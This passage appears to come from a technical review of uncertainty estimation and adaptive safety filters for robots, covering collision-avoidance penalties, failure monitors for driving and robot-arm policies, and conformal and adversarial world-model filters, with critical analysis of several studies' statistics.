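An early method used uncertainty to control a robot's speed. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, trained several networks to predict from a camera image and a planned series of commands whether the robot would hit something. Each network learned from its own bootstrap sample and also used Monte Carlo dropout. If f is a network's output before its conversion into a probability, the robot's cautious estimate of the collision risk is

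P = L( mean of f + λ · standard deviation of f ), with L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y))

The planner multiplies P by the square of the speed to get the collision cost. Suppose the networks' outputs have a mean of −4. If the networks agree, P is about 2%. If their outputs have a standard deviation of 3 and λ is 1, P is 27%, and the robot has to slow to about a quarter of its speed to keep the same collision cost. The robot must have a few collisions to learn to predict them, and this rule keeps the first ones at low speed.

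In a simulation with a drone and one pillar, the rule lowered crash speeds during training. Caution alone could have had the same effect, so Kahn and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and left the drone further from its target speed. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but the drone performed its task far worse. The uncertainty estimate gave a better trade-off between safety and task performance than any of the constants, which suggests that it contained information about where the drone might crash.

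The tests on real robots were small. A drone flying around a single obstacle had fewer crashes with the rule, especially at high speed, but it took longer to approach its target speed. A model car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s, but with only two training runs per setting, the difference could easily be due to chance.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) extended the method to a moving obstacle. Its agent steers away from uncertain regions instead of slowing down, because braking is not always safe, for example on a highway. The agent learned in simulation with obstacles that cooperate to avoid collisions. When its sensor readings were then corrupted, average uncertainty rose from 0.36 to between 0.82 and 2.41. The agent had fewer collisions than one without the uncertainty penalty when the readings were noisy or left out the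 obstacle's position or velocity. When a fifth of the readings were missing, the penalty did not reduce collisions, even though uncertainty was five times its usual level.

Lütjens and colleagues also tested the agent with obstacles that would not give way, and uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that dropout may have produced overconfident estimates, or that the networks may not have treated these obstacles as new, because even cooperative obstacles move in straight lines when they are far away. In the second case, the uncertainty estimate would be working as intended, because the obstacle's movement was familiar even though the obstacle had become more dangerous.

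### Warnings before a car leaves the road

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested uncertainty as a warning signal on 265 failures in a driving simulator. A network trained to imitate human drivers steered the car, which only had to stay on the road. The uncertainty was the variance among the steering angles predicted by several such networks, or by one network run repeatedly with dropout. This measures disagreement about the action, whereas a dynamics ensemble measures disagreement about the next state.

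The networks had trained only on images of sunny weather. Some failures happened in darkness or severe weather, others in milder rain, fog or snow, and a third group in sunshine with steering networks that the researchers had deliberately made faulty. The table shows the share of failures detected one, two and three seconds ahead, followed by the share of alarms that were correct. SelfOracle is an earlier monitor that measures how badly a network reconstructs the camera image.

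| Monitor | 1 second ahead | 2 seconds ahead | 3 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% / 39% | 95% / 38% | 83% / 34% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% / 81% | 97% / 81% | 84% / 71% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 84% / 89% |
| SelfOracle | 94% / 67% | 79% / 60% | 64% / 53% |

Dropout detected about as many failures as the ensembles but raised many more false alarms. It also took 13.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 2.5 for the ensemble of five. Earlier work in the same simulator suggests that three seconds is enough time to prevent a failure at the car's speed of 30 miles per hour.

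At three seconds, the ensemble of five detected every failure in the severe conditions but only 70% of those in the milder ones, perhaps because the milder scenes looked more like the training images. It detected 81% of the failures of faulty networks in sunshine. The weather in those runs was familiar, but the view from a car drifting towards the roadside was probably unusual.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Grewal and colleagues chose the confidence level for each monitor's threshold based on how well the monitor scored on the same failures. They also give conflicting accounts of whether they counted false alarms in ordinary sunny driving or in the altered conditions. Since every failure was a car leaving the road, the results don't show whether disagreement rises before a collision with another road user.

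### Robot arms that drop things

Many recent robot-arm policies imitate human demonstrations and generate a short sequence of movements at a time. Failure here means not completing the task, for example because the arm dropped a block, and is not always dangerous. Most monitors for these policies learn only from successful runs, since nobody can list every way to fail. They also use a conformal threshold calibrated on successful runs, which limits false alarms but not missed failures.

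Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared nine scores for this purpose. The most consistent one estimates how typical the current observation is of the demonstrations the policy was trained on. With the best score for each task, balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robot arms. Balanced accuracy here is the average of two shares, the failures detected and the successes not flagged. Choosing one score in advance for all tasks would give somewhat lower accuracy.

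When Xu and colleagues changed the starting conditions on the real arms, for instance by crumpling the towel to be folded, some monitors flagged nearly all successful runs as well. Many alarms came at the moment of a visible mishap, such as a part slipping out of the gripper, which is early enough to stop the arm but too late to prevent the slip.

A robot can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, so FIPER (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*) raises an alarm only if two scores are high. One score measures how unfamiliar recent observations are, and the other measures how widely the policy's possible movements are scattered. The table compares this rule with a rule that needs only one high score, using different ways of setting the threshold. The results are averages over five tasks, and the last column is the average time of correct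 alarms as a share of the longest permitted run.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures detected | Successes flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Set separately for each time step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Both scores high | Band calibrated on whole runs | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Either score high | Constant over the run | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Either score high | Set separately for each time step | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |

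Earlier alarms came with more false alarms. The last rule detected every failure almost at once, but only because it flagged nearly every run. The second rule guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 1% to 10%, depending on the setting, but only for familiar runs. It flagged 16% of successes in the test, which also included successes under altered conditions.

Neither FIPER score measures ensemble disagreement, but Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) tested it directly in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. Their policies refine random noise step by step into a movement. They trained two copies of each policy and measured how differently the copies would refine the same unfinished movement. This disagreement predicted failures with a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 64% for the score that had done best in Xu and colleagues' study.

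Disagreement did better only because it raised fewer false alarms over harmless novelty. It left 81% of successful runs unflagged, compared with 58% for the other score. Together with the balanced accuracies, this implies that disagreement detected fewer failures, about 63% compared with about 70%.

Its accuracy also varied between settings, with 79% on a simulated benchmark that alters camera angles and object layouts but 64% on a simpler pushing task. On a real arm, using four copies instead of two raised accuracy from 73% to 78%, but each decision then took 2.5 times as long as with the policy alone.

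Two other recent comparisons are consistent with these results. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty from a single trained policy. It was 79% accurate on one benchmark, with alarms coming on average almost halfway through the permitted time, but trained ensembles did better on another benchmark. *ReAP* (2026) found that monitors based on uncertainty about the action often warn earlier but less accurately than monitors for unfamiliar observations.

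Policies in an ensemble can disagree even when nothing is wrong. If a robot can pass a chair on the left or the right, half may choose each side, making the variance large even though both routes are safe. Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, propose subtracting the disagreement in the most similar familiar situation, where any disagreement should come from equally good options. They tested this only in a simple gridworld.

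A policy can also fail confidently. For example, a robot arm may keep reaching for a cup in the wrong place, with no hesitation that a monitor could detect. The Sentinel monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore has two parts. One detects erratic changes in the planned movements, and the other uses a vision-language model to check whether the arm is making progress. Sentinel detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them.

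### A predictable obstacle can still hit the robot

Wang tested the uncertainty penalty itself on a task where most hazards are familiar. A simulated robot crosses a 10-metre square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, and a collision ends the run. The robot measures distances with lidar, a light-based sensor, but has no direct information about how the obstacles move. Wang trained four world models on the same 200 runs: a recurrent state-space model, an ensemble of three networks, and two single models, one with and one without built-in physics.

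The planner was the same throughout. At each step it sampled 50 sequences of ten actions and chose the one with the lowest

cost = predicted distance to the goal + λ · risk

apart from a small charge for large actions. Wang then compared four signals for the risk. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision at three penalty weights, and each signal's AUC for detecting collisions.

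| Risk signal | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about the next state | 26% | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Predictor trained on past collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% | not reported |
| Minimum lidar distance | 26% | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

Disagreement was a poor predictor of closeness to an obstacle. The correlation between them was 0.11 across about 50,000 states, with values of 0.04 in open space, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones.

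Wang's explanation is that a moving obstacle becomes predictable once the robot has observed it. Suppose a trolley rolls across the robot's path at a constant speed. All the models can predict where it will be in two seconds, so they agree, even though the robot will crash if it drives into the trolley. The models may disagree far more about an empty corner of the arena that rarely appears in the training data.

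A penalty on disagreement can then steer the robot towards the trolley. Suppose a route through the empty corner ends 2.0 metres from the goal with a disagreement of 0.3, and a route in front of the trolley ends 2.2 metres away with a disagreement of 0.05. Without a penalty, the robot takes the empty route. At λ = 1, distance plus penalty comes to 2.30 for the empty route and 2.25 for the other, so the robot takes the dangerous one. At λ = 5, the totals are 3.50 and 2.45, and the robot prefers the dangerous route even more strongly.

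Better calibration would not solve this problem, because all four models had already passed a calibration test.

### How much the navigation study proves

The evidence that the penalty increased collisions is weak. With 200 runs per setting, collision rates of 26% and 34% correspond to 52 and 68 collisions. Treating the two sets of runs as independent gives a z-score of about 1.75, a p-value of about 0.08, and a 95% interval from 1 percentage point fewer collisions to 17 points more. Wang used the same starting positions and obstacles in every setting, so a paired test could have been more sensitive, but the paper's paired test compares disagreement with the trained collision predictor at λ = 5, not with no penalty. The data therefore give much stronger support to the conclusion that the penalty did not help than to the conclusion that it did harm.

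Wang also describes disagreement as anti-correlated with safety, which is a stronger claim than the figures support. The overall correlation with closeness to obstacles is slightly positive, and an AUC of 0.60 means disagreement tended to be a little higher for collisions than for other steps. The correlation of −0.06 near moving obstacles is practically zero. The definition of closeness also contains an error. Closeness is defined as the negative of a distance, so it can never be positive, yet the paper selects states near obstacles by requiring closeness to exceed 0.8.

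Part of the weak correlation may come from how Wang measured disagreement. A standard deviation calculated from three independent predictions of one quantity is typically off by almost half, compared with about a third for five predictions. For the ensemble, the published formula also covers only six quantities, which describe the robot's own position, heading and speeds. There is no obvious reason for disagreement about the robot's own movement to be higher near an obstacle. An ensemble that also predicted the obstacles' movements might have done better, though its predictions would still agree for a trolley moving at constant speed.

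It is also unclear which model produced the results. When Wang compared the four models without a risk signal, their collision rates were 12%, 14%, 18% and 38%. None of these rates matches the 26% at λ = 0, and neither does their average of 20.5%.

More importantly, the planner's cost has no term for collisions. At λ = 0, it depends only on distance to the goal and action size, so only the risk signal can steer the planner away from obstacles. CAP, by contrast, adds uncertainty to a predicted cost that already includes known hazards. Wang's experiment shows that disagreement cannot replace a collision cost, but it does not test whether adding disagreement to one helps.

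This also makes the success of the lidar signal less surprising. The planner computes the signal by measuring how close each planned route comes to the currently observed positions of the obstacles. Since a collision means being too close to an obstacle, an AUC of 1.00 is almost automatic. The drop from 26% to 1% shows how much a robot gains from checking its route against obstacles it has already detected.

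The predictor trained on past collisions would be more useful where no sensor measures the danger directly, but its AUC of 0.97 is hard to explain. According to the paper, its only inputs are the robot's own state and action. The obstacles are in new random positions in every run, so these inputs should be little help in predicting a collision. The high AUC suggests that the predictor had information that the paper does not mention.

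Wang limits the claim to tasks with partial observability and sharp costs, where a small change in the action can turn a safe step into a collision. Wang grants that uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly when the agent observes everything and the dynamics are smooth.

### Unfamiliar states and familiar hazards

Wang's results can be reconciled with the successes of uncertainty penalties and alarms, because uncertainty estimates help when the robot fails in situations unlike its model's training data. The car in Grewal and colleagues' simulator left the road in weather that was missing from the training images, and the agent in Lütjens and colleagues' simulator received a kind of sensor reading it had never encountered. UNISafe's uncertainty term likewise prevented failures mainly when its training data contained few examples of them.

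Lack of data does not seem to have caused most of the collisions of Wang's robot. When the model without built-in physics learned from 400 runs instead of 25, its prediction error fell by 70%, but the collision rate fell only from 16% to 14%.

The benefit of an alarm triggered by disagreement depends on the mix of failures. Suppose the alarm prevents 90% of failures in unfamiliar states and 5% of those caused by familiar hazards. If 80 of 100 failures occur in unfamiliar states, it prevents 73 in total. If only 20 do, it prevents 22. As the robot learns from more data, it avoids many of the failures in unfamiliar states. Familiar hazards then cause a larger share of the remaining failures, so the same alarm prevents a smaller share of all failures.

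Safety also depends on how the robot responds to uncertainty. A penalty on uncertainty makes the planner look for a less uncertain route, which may lead closer to a familiar hazard. Slowing down, as in Kahn and colleagues' method, makes a collision less severe, but Lütjens and colleagues point out that it is not always safe.

For familiar hazards, the robot needs a signal that measures danger itself, such as distance to an obstacle or a prediction learned from recorded failures. *SAFE* (2025) takes the second approach for robot arms, training a detector on the policy's internal signals from successful and failed runs. The detector also works on tasks outside its training data. In *ReAP*'s comparison, SAFE was competitive in several settings, but its performance varied between policies.

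Conversely, Kahn and colleagues warn that a network trained to recognise danger may judge an unsafe place to be safe if it is unlike anything in the training data. Their 2017 formula uses both the mean of the networks' predictions, which rises near hazards they have learned to recognise, and the standard deviation, which should rise where they have learned too little. The formula measures uncertainty about collisions, not about every detail of the next state, so an unpredictable but harmless rug need not slow the robot.

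### Checking a signal before the robot relies on it

Wang proposes a check to determine whether a signal is suitable as a measure of risk:

1. Record runs with known outcomes, and keep some of them out of all training.
2. Calculate the correlation between the signal and the recorded failures, or the AUC if each outcome is simply a failure or not.
3. Reject the signal if the correlation is between −0.3 and 0.3, or if the AUC is below 0.65.
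4. If the signal passes, use the smallest penalty weight that meets the safety target.
5. Keep measuring the AUC while the robot operates, and switch to a more direct measurement if it falls.

A test of prediction error cannot establish whether disagreement precedes failures, but this is easy to check directly. In Wang's task, disagreement would have failed the check, with a correlation of 0.11 and an AUC of 0.60. Rescaling the signal would not have changed the AUC, because rescaling preserves the ranking.

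The rule for correlations, however, should require the correlation to be positive. As written, it accepts a signal with a correlation of −0.5. Such a signal tends to be lower where failures happen, so penalizing it would push the robot towards them.

The AUC is also the better choice for rare failures. Suppose 1% of steps lead to a failure, and the signal is normally distributed with a mean two standard deviations higher for those steps. Its AUC is 0.92, but its correlation with the failures is only about 0.2, so the first rule would reject a good signal.

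The result is uncertain when there are few failures. With 20 recorded failures and many safe steps, an AUC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the check could not reliably distinguish a signal just above the limit from Wang's 0.60. Steps from the same crash don't count as separate failures.

A high overall AUC can also hide a type of hazard that the signal misses. If the AUC is 0.95 for 90% of failures and 0.30 for the other 10%, the overall AUC is 0.885, well above the limit. The designer should therefore calculate the AUC separately for each type of hazard, such as fixed obstacles, moving obstacles and falls. Like group-wise calibration, this requires enough recorded failures of each type.

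## Can a safety filter adjust when its model turns out to be wrong?

Ensemble disagreement estimates a model's error before the robot acts. One step later, the robot can measure the error by comparing the prediction with its new observation. A safety filter can use these measured errors to become stricter while the robot runs, for example when the floor turns out to be slippery. This helps only if the errors appear before the harm does and the robot still has a working fallback.

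### A threshold that moves

A fixed conformal threshold is valid only for new examples of the same kind as the held-out ones. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced a method that drops this condition by adjusting the threshold after every step.

Suppose a filter draws a circle around each predicted position of the robot, and the true position may fall outside it on a share δ of the steps. The radius is a quantile of the past errors, set so that a share δₜ of them would exceed it. After each step, the rule is

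δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + η(δ − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the robot ended up outside the circle and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. The rule resembles the one CAP uses to adjust its penalty weight. With δ = 0.2 and η = 0.05, an error lowers δₜ by 0.04 and a correct step raises it by 0.01. The table follows four steps, with the stored errors held at 99 for simplicity.

| What happened | δₜ for the next step | Next radius |
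|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 80th smallest error |
| Robot outside the circle | 0.16 | 84th |
| Outside again | 0.12 | 88th |
| Inside | 0.13 | 87th |
| Inside | 0.14 | 86th |

Five errors in a row from the start bring δₜ to zero. The radius then becomes infinite, so the next step cannot be an error. For this reason δₜ never falls below −η, and by the same argument it never rises above 1 + η. Over T steps, the changes in δₜ add up to η times (δT minus the number of errors). Since that sum is limited, the observed error rate can differ from δ by at most

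(max{δ₁, 1 − δ₁} + η) / (ηT)

which is 17/T in the example. After 100 steps the error rate is at most 37%, and after 1,000 it is at most 21.7%. The proof assumes nothing about the data, so the bound still holds when the filter itself leads the robot into new places, which can invalidate a fixed threshold.

The bound limits only the long-run average error rate, not the chance of an error at any particular moment. At ten steps a second, it would allow about 200 errors in 1,000 steps, which take less than two minutes, and all of them could happen in doorways. Even a useless filter could satisfy the bound by using an infinite radius on 80% of the steps and an impossibly small one on the rest.

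With a larger η, the radius adjusts faster but swings between too wide and too narrow. Gibbs and Candès used η = 0.005 to predict how much stock prices would fluctuate each day. Over two-year windows, their 90% intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when the fixed method failed. A two-year average is less suitable for judging a robot than a market forecast, because a single error by the robot could hurt someone.

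### Correcting the safety value

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to a learned safety value, which is negative when the robot can no longer avoid a failure. The method, ACoFi, estimates the value of an action before the robot takes it, then computes a new estimate from the next observation. If the first estimate was 0.5 and the second is 0.3, the first was too optimistic by about 0.2. ACoFi turns these overestimates into a margin. The fallback policy takes over when the estimated value of the next proposed action does not exceed the margin plus a small threshold.

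In one test, a simulated car learned at constant speed and then faced random disturbances to its speed, steering or both. It violated the safety condition on 3.4 to 4.8 of about 600 steps per run with a fixed threshold, and on 1.7 to 2.4 with ACoFi. The car always reached its goals. The second test was harder because it had both fixed and movable obstacles and provided only camera images for steering. The table shows averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

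| Filter | Steps in violation | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, δ = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| ACoFi, δ = 0.2 | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, δ = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

ACoFi used the fallback about as often as the fixed-threshold filter did, so its advantage probably came from better timing. Both filters prevented the car from reaching most of its goals.

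In these tests, a violation is a step on which the learned safety value was too low, not a collision. If the network wrongly rates a dangerous state as safe, the table therefore shows no violation. The guarantee has the same limitation, and Huriot and colleagues call it soft. It also limits the error rate over all steps together, although the paper states the 20% limit for the task policy's steps alone. At δ = 0.2, the task policy controlled the car on 576 steps. If all 200 permitted errors fell on those steps, its error rate would be 35%.

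### Comparing predictions with observations

*When World Models Lie* shows how ACoFi can fail to detect that its model is wrong. A simulated car learned from 1,500 runs on normal ground, then entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast. In the example run, ACoFi's measured error stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, and the car hit an obstacle. The network had learned its safety values inside the wrong world model, so its successive estimates agreed with each other even though they were wrong.

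UNISafe, the ensemble-based filter by Seo and colleagues, also let the car crash. Its disagreement score stayed below the alarm threshold until the collision and was no higher inside the slippery zone than outside. The networks had all learned the same normal dynamics, so they made the same wrong prediction. But the difference between the predicted and observed latent states rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone.

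The paper's own filter uses that difference:

1. Infer the current latent state from the new observation, and measure its distance from the state the world model predicted.
2. Add this error to the stored ones, and use adaptive conformal inference to compute a radius.
3. Predict the next latent state under the action that the task policy proposes.
4. Search within the radius around this prediction for the latent state with the lowest safety value.
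5. Allow the action if even this lowest value is above the threshold. Otherwise, use the fallback.

In the slippery zone, the growing radius soon included states close to the obstacle, and the fallback steered the car away.

Unlike UNISafe, this filter does not treat an unfamiliar place as a failure. Suppose the wheeled robot drives onto an unfamiliar rug and its position errors grow to 30 cm. If the nearest chair is 3 m away, every position within the radius is safe and the robot can continue. If the chair is 40 cm away and the robot needs 20 cm to stop, the same error triggers the fallback.

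A cap on the radius keeps the search away from latent states that don't correspond to any physical state. The designer sets the cap from whole calibration runs, and the filter uses it as the radius until it has collected some prediction errors. The guarantee is weak. With the settings for the real robot arm, there is a 75% chance that the error exceeds the radius on at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the steps, where T is the number of steps in the run. For a ten-second run at 15 steps a second, that limit is 56%. The guarantee covers prediction errors, not failures, and it assumes that the run resembles the calibration runs, which according to the paper may not hold once the fallback intervenes.

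The experiments are more encouraging. A simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, using a world model trained on 3,000 runs. Under ordinary conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the other filters. When the researchers delayed the camera images or made the model predict over the wrong time step, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled the arm. The new filter had the highest success rate under those conditions.

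A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws with each of four filters in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. Under ordinary conditions, all the filters rescued many of the failed throws. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the new filter rescued many. When images were delayed by ten steps, or two thirds of a second, the best of the other filters rescued half as many throws as the new one. The search for the worst state raised the computing time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, within the 67 available.

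### Training against the worst plausible outcome

A filter can also prepare for errors before they happen. The method in Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, is called LUCID. It trains the fallback policy against an adversary that chooses the worst plausible outcome of every action. The safety value becomes

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ min_f E[V(z′)] }

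where ℓ(z) is the safety margin of the current latent state, f is the distribution of next states that the adversary chooses, and E is the average over f. UNISafe's equation has no inner minimum.

The adversary may choose only distributions close to the one the world model predicts, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model gives an outcome probability p, a distribution that makes that outcome certain has a divergence of ln(1/p). For example, when a robot tilts an opaque bottle, assuming a spill has a divergence of 0.69 if the model gives a spill a 50% chance, and 4.6 if it gives a 1% chance. A higher limit on the divergence therefore means the robot prepares for less likely outcomes. LUCID sets this limit by conformal prediction on held-out runs. A second calibrated score keeps the adversary away from latent states that do not resemble the training data.

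The filter's errors depend heavily on the size of the limit. In a test with a simulated car pushed off course by random disturbances, the filter with the calibrated limit accepted 7% of unsafe states and refused 2% of safe ones. Halving the limit raised the share of unsafe states accepted to 27%, while doubling it raised the share of safe states refused to 73%. Without the score that excludes unfamiliar latent states, the filter refused 76% of safe states.

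Seo and Bajcsy then tested LUCID on a simulated arm that tilts one block to slide a second block onto a third. They varied the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness without telling the robot, and ran each policy 2,000 times. In another test they fixed these properties, so uncertainty came only from the world model's approximations and from partial observability, since small differences in a block's angle are hard to see in the images. The table shows success and failure rates; the remaining runs were unfinished. The ordinary filter uses the average predicted outcome.

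| Task policy | Block properties | No filter | Ordinary filter | LUCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Varied | 44% / 54% | 45% / 54% | 73% / 19% |
| Imitation | Varied | 55% / 42% | 56% / 40% | 63% / 24% |
| Reinforcement learning | Fixed | 43% / 56% | 60% / 39% | 81% / 18% |
| Imitation | Fixed | 47% / 51% | 57% / 35% | 66% / 25% |

LUCID clearly helps even when the physics is fixed, although the test does not separate partial observability from approximation error. Its failure rates were almost the same with fixed physics as with varying physics, so varying physics probably does not cause most of its remaining failures. None of these comparisons includes a filter based on ensemble disagreement.

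A filter can also prevent a failure but leave the task unfinished. When the researchers replayed 100 successful human-steered runs under 20 different sets of block properties, the failure rate was 47% without a filter and 11% with LUCID. The success rate rose only from 33% to 34%, so nearly all the prevented failures became unfinished runs.

LUCID reduced the failure rate of safety filtering from 44% to 13% on a real robot arm that slid a fried egg onto a plate from a spatula, with tape on the spatula to vary the friction. In a separate test, the robot sampled eight possible movements and chose the one with the best predicted outcome. When it instead chose the movement whose worst plausible outcome was best, successes rose from 7 to 14 in 20 trials.

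### What each approach needs

| Filter | What makes it cautious | When it can miss a danger |
|---|---|---|
| ACoFi | Safety values that turn out too optimistic | The values are wrong but consistent with each other |
| *When World Models Lie* | Observed latent states that differ from the predicted ones | No difference appears before the harm |
| LUCID | Bad outcomes that the world model considers plausible | The world model has not learned that the outcome is possible |

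All three need a fallback that works. Mootz and colleagues prove that their limit on accepted hazards also limits the chance of the robot entering an unrecoverable state, but only if the fallback always keeps the robot in recoverable states. The block task shows how much the fallback can matter. With the reinforcement-learning policy and varied block properties, 82% of the runs in which the ordinary filter intervened still ended in failure, compared with 20% for LUCID. Part of this gap may be due to timing, because the ordinary filter tended to intervene late, when even a good fallback might not have helped.

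ACoFi and the filter in *When World Models Lie* also need feedback before the harm occurs. Suppose a robot travels at 1 m/s, runs ten control steps a second and needs 0.5 m to stop. If the filter needs five errors in a row to reach full caution, the robot travels another 0.5 m first. A slippery patch that begins less than a metre before a chair could cause a collision, unless a smaller increase in the radius is enough to trigger the fallback. LUCID does not have this delay, but it also does not learn from errors while the robot runs.

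A designer who knows what might change can combine the two ideas. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) uses a bank of physics models with different values for properties such as wind or tyre grip. At each step, the filter ranks the models by their prediction error over the last few steps and keeps the best one and any that are nearly as good. An action must satisfy a barrier condition, which limits how fast safety may fall, under every model kept. In a simulation with sudden wind reversals and an unknown load, a drone using this filter reached its goal safely from every starting point, while the success rates of other adaptive and robust filters ranged from 0% to 88%. The guarantee requires at least one of the kept models to predict an outcome no safer than the real one, and the designer has to choose by experiment how many models to keep.

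Adjusting to prediction errors does not help with a hazard that causes no such error beforehand. In the wax experiment by Kim and colleagues, an ordinary camera could not measure the temperature, so a model could predict every image correctly while the wax grew too hot. An encoder that leaves out a visible hazard creates the same problem. If neither the predicted nor the observed latent state contains the block in the maze, comparing them cannot reveal it.

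The disappearance of the obstacle from Kwon and colleagues' world model is a more hopeful case, because new images could bring the obstacle back into the latent state. Comparing that state with the model's prediction might then reveal the loss that ensemble disagreement missed. Kwon and colleagues did not test this, and the change over a single step may be too small to notice.

When a robot approaches a cabinet with a person behind it, every new image can match the prediction, so the measured error stays low. The filter may relax after a long run of correct predictions. LUCID could prepare for the person only if its model had learned that people sometimes step out there. The other two filters get no sign of danger until the person appears, when the robot may be too close to stop.
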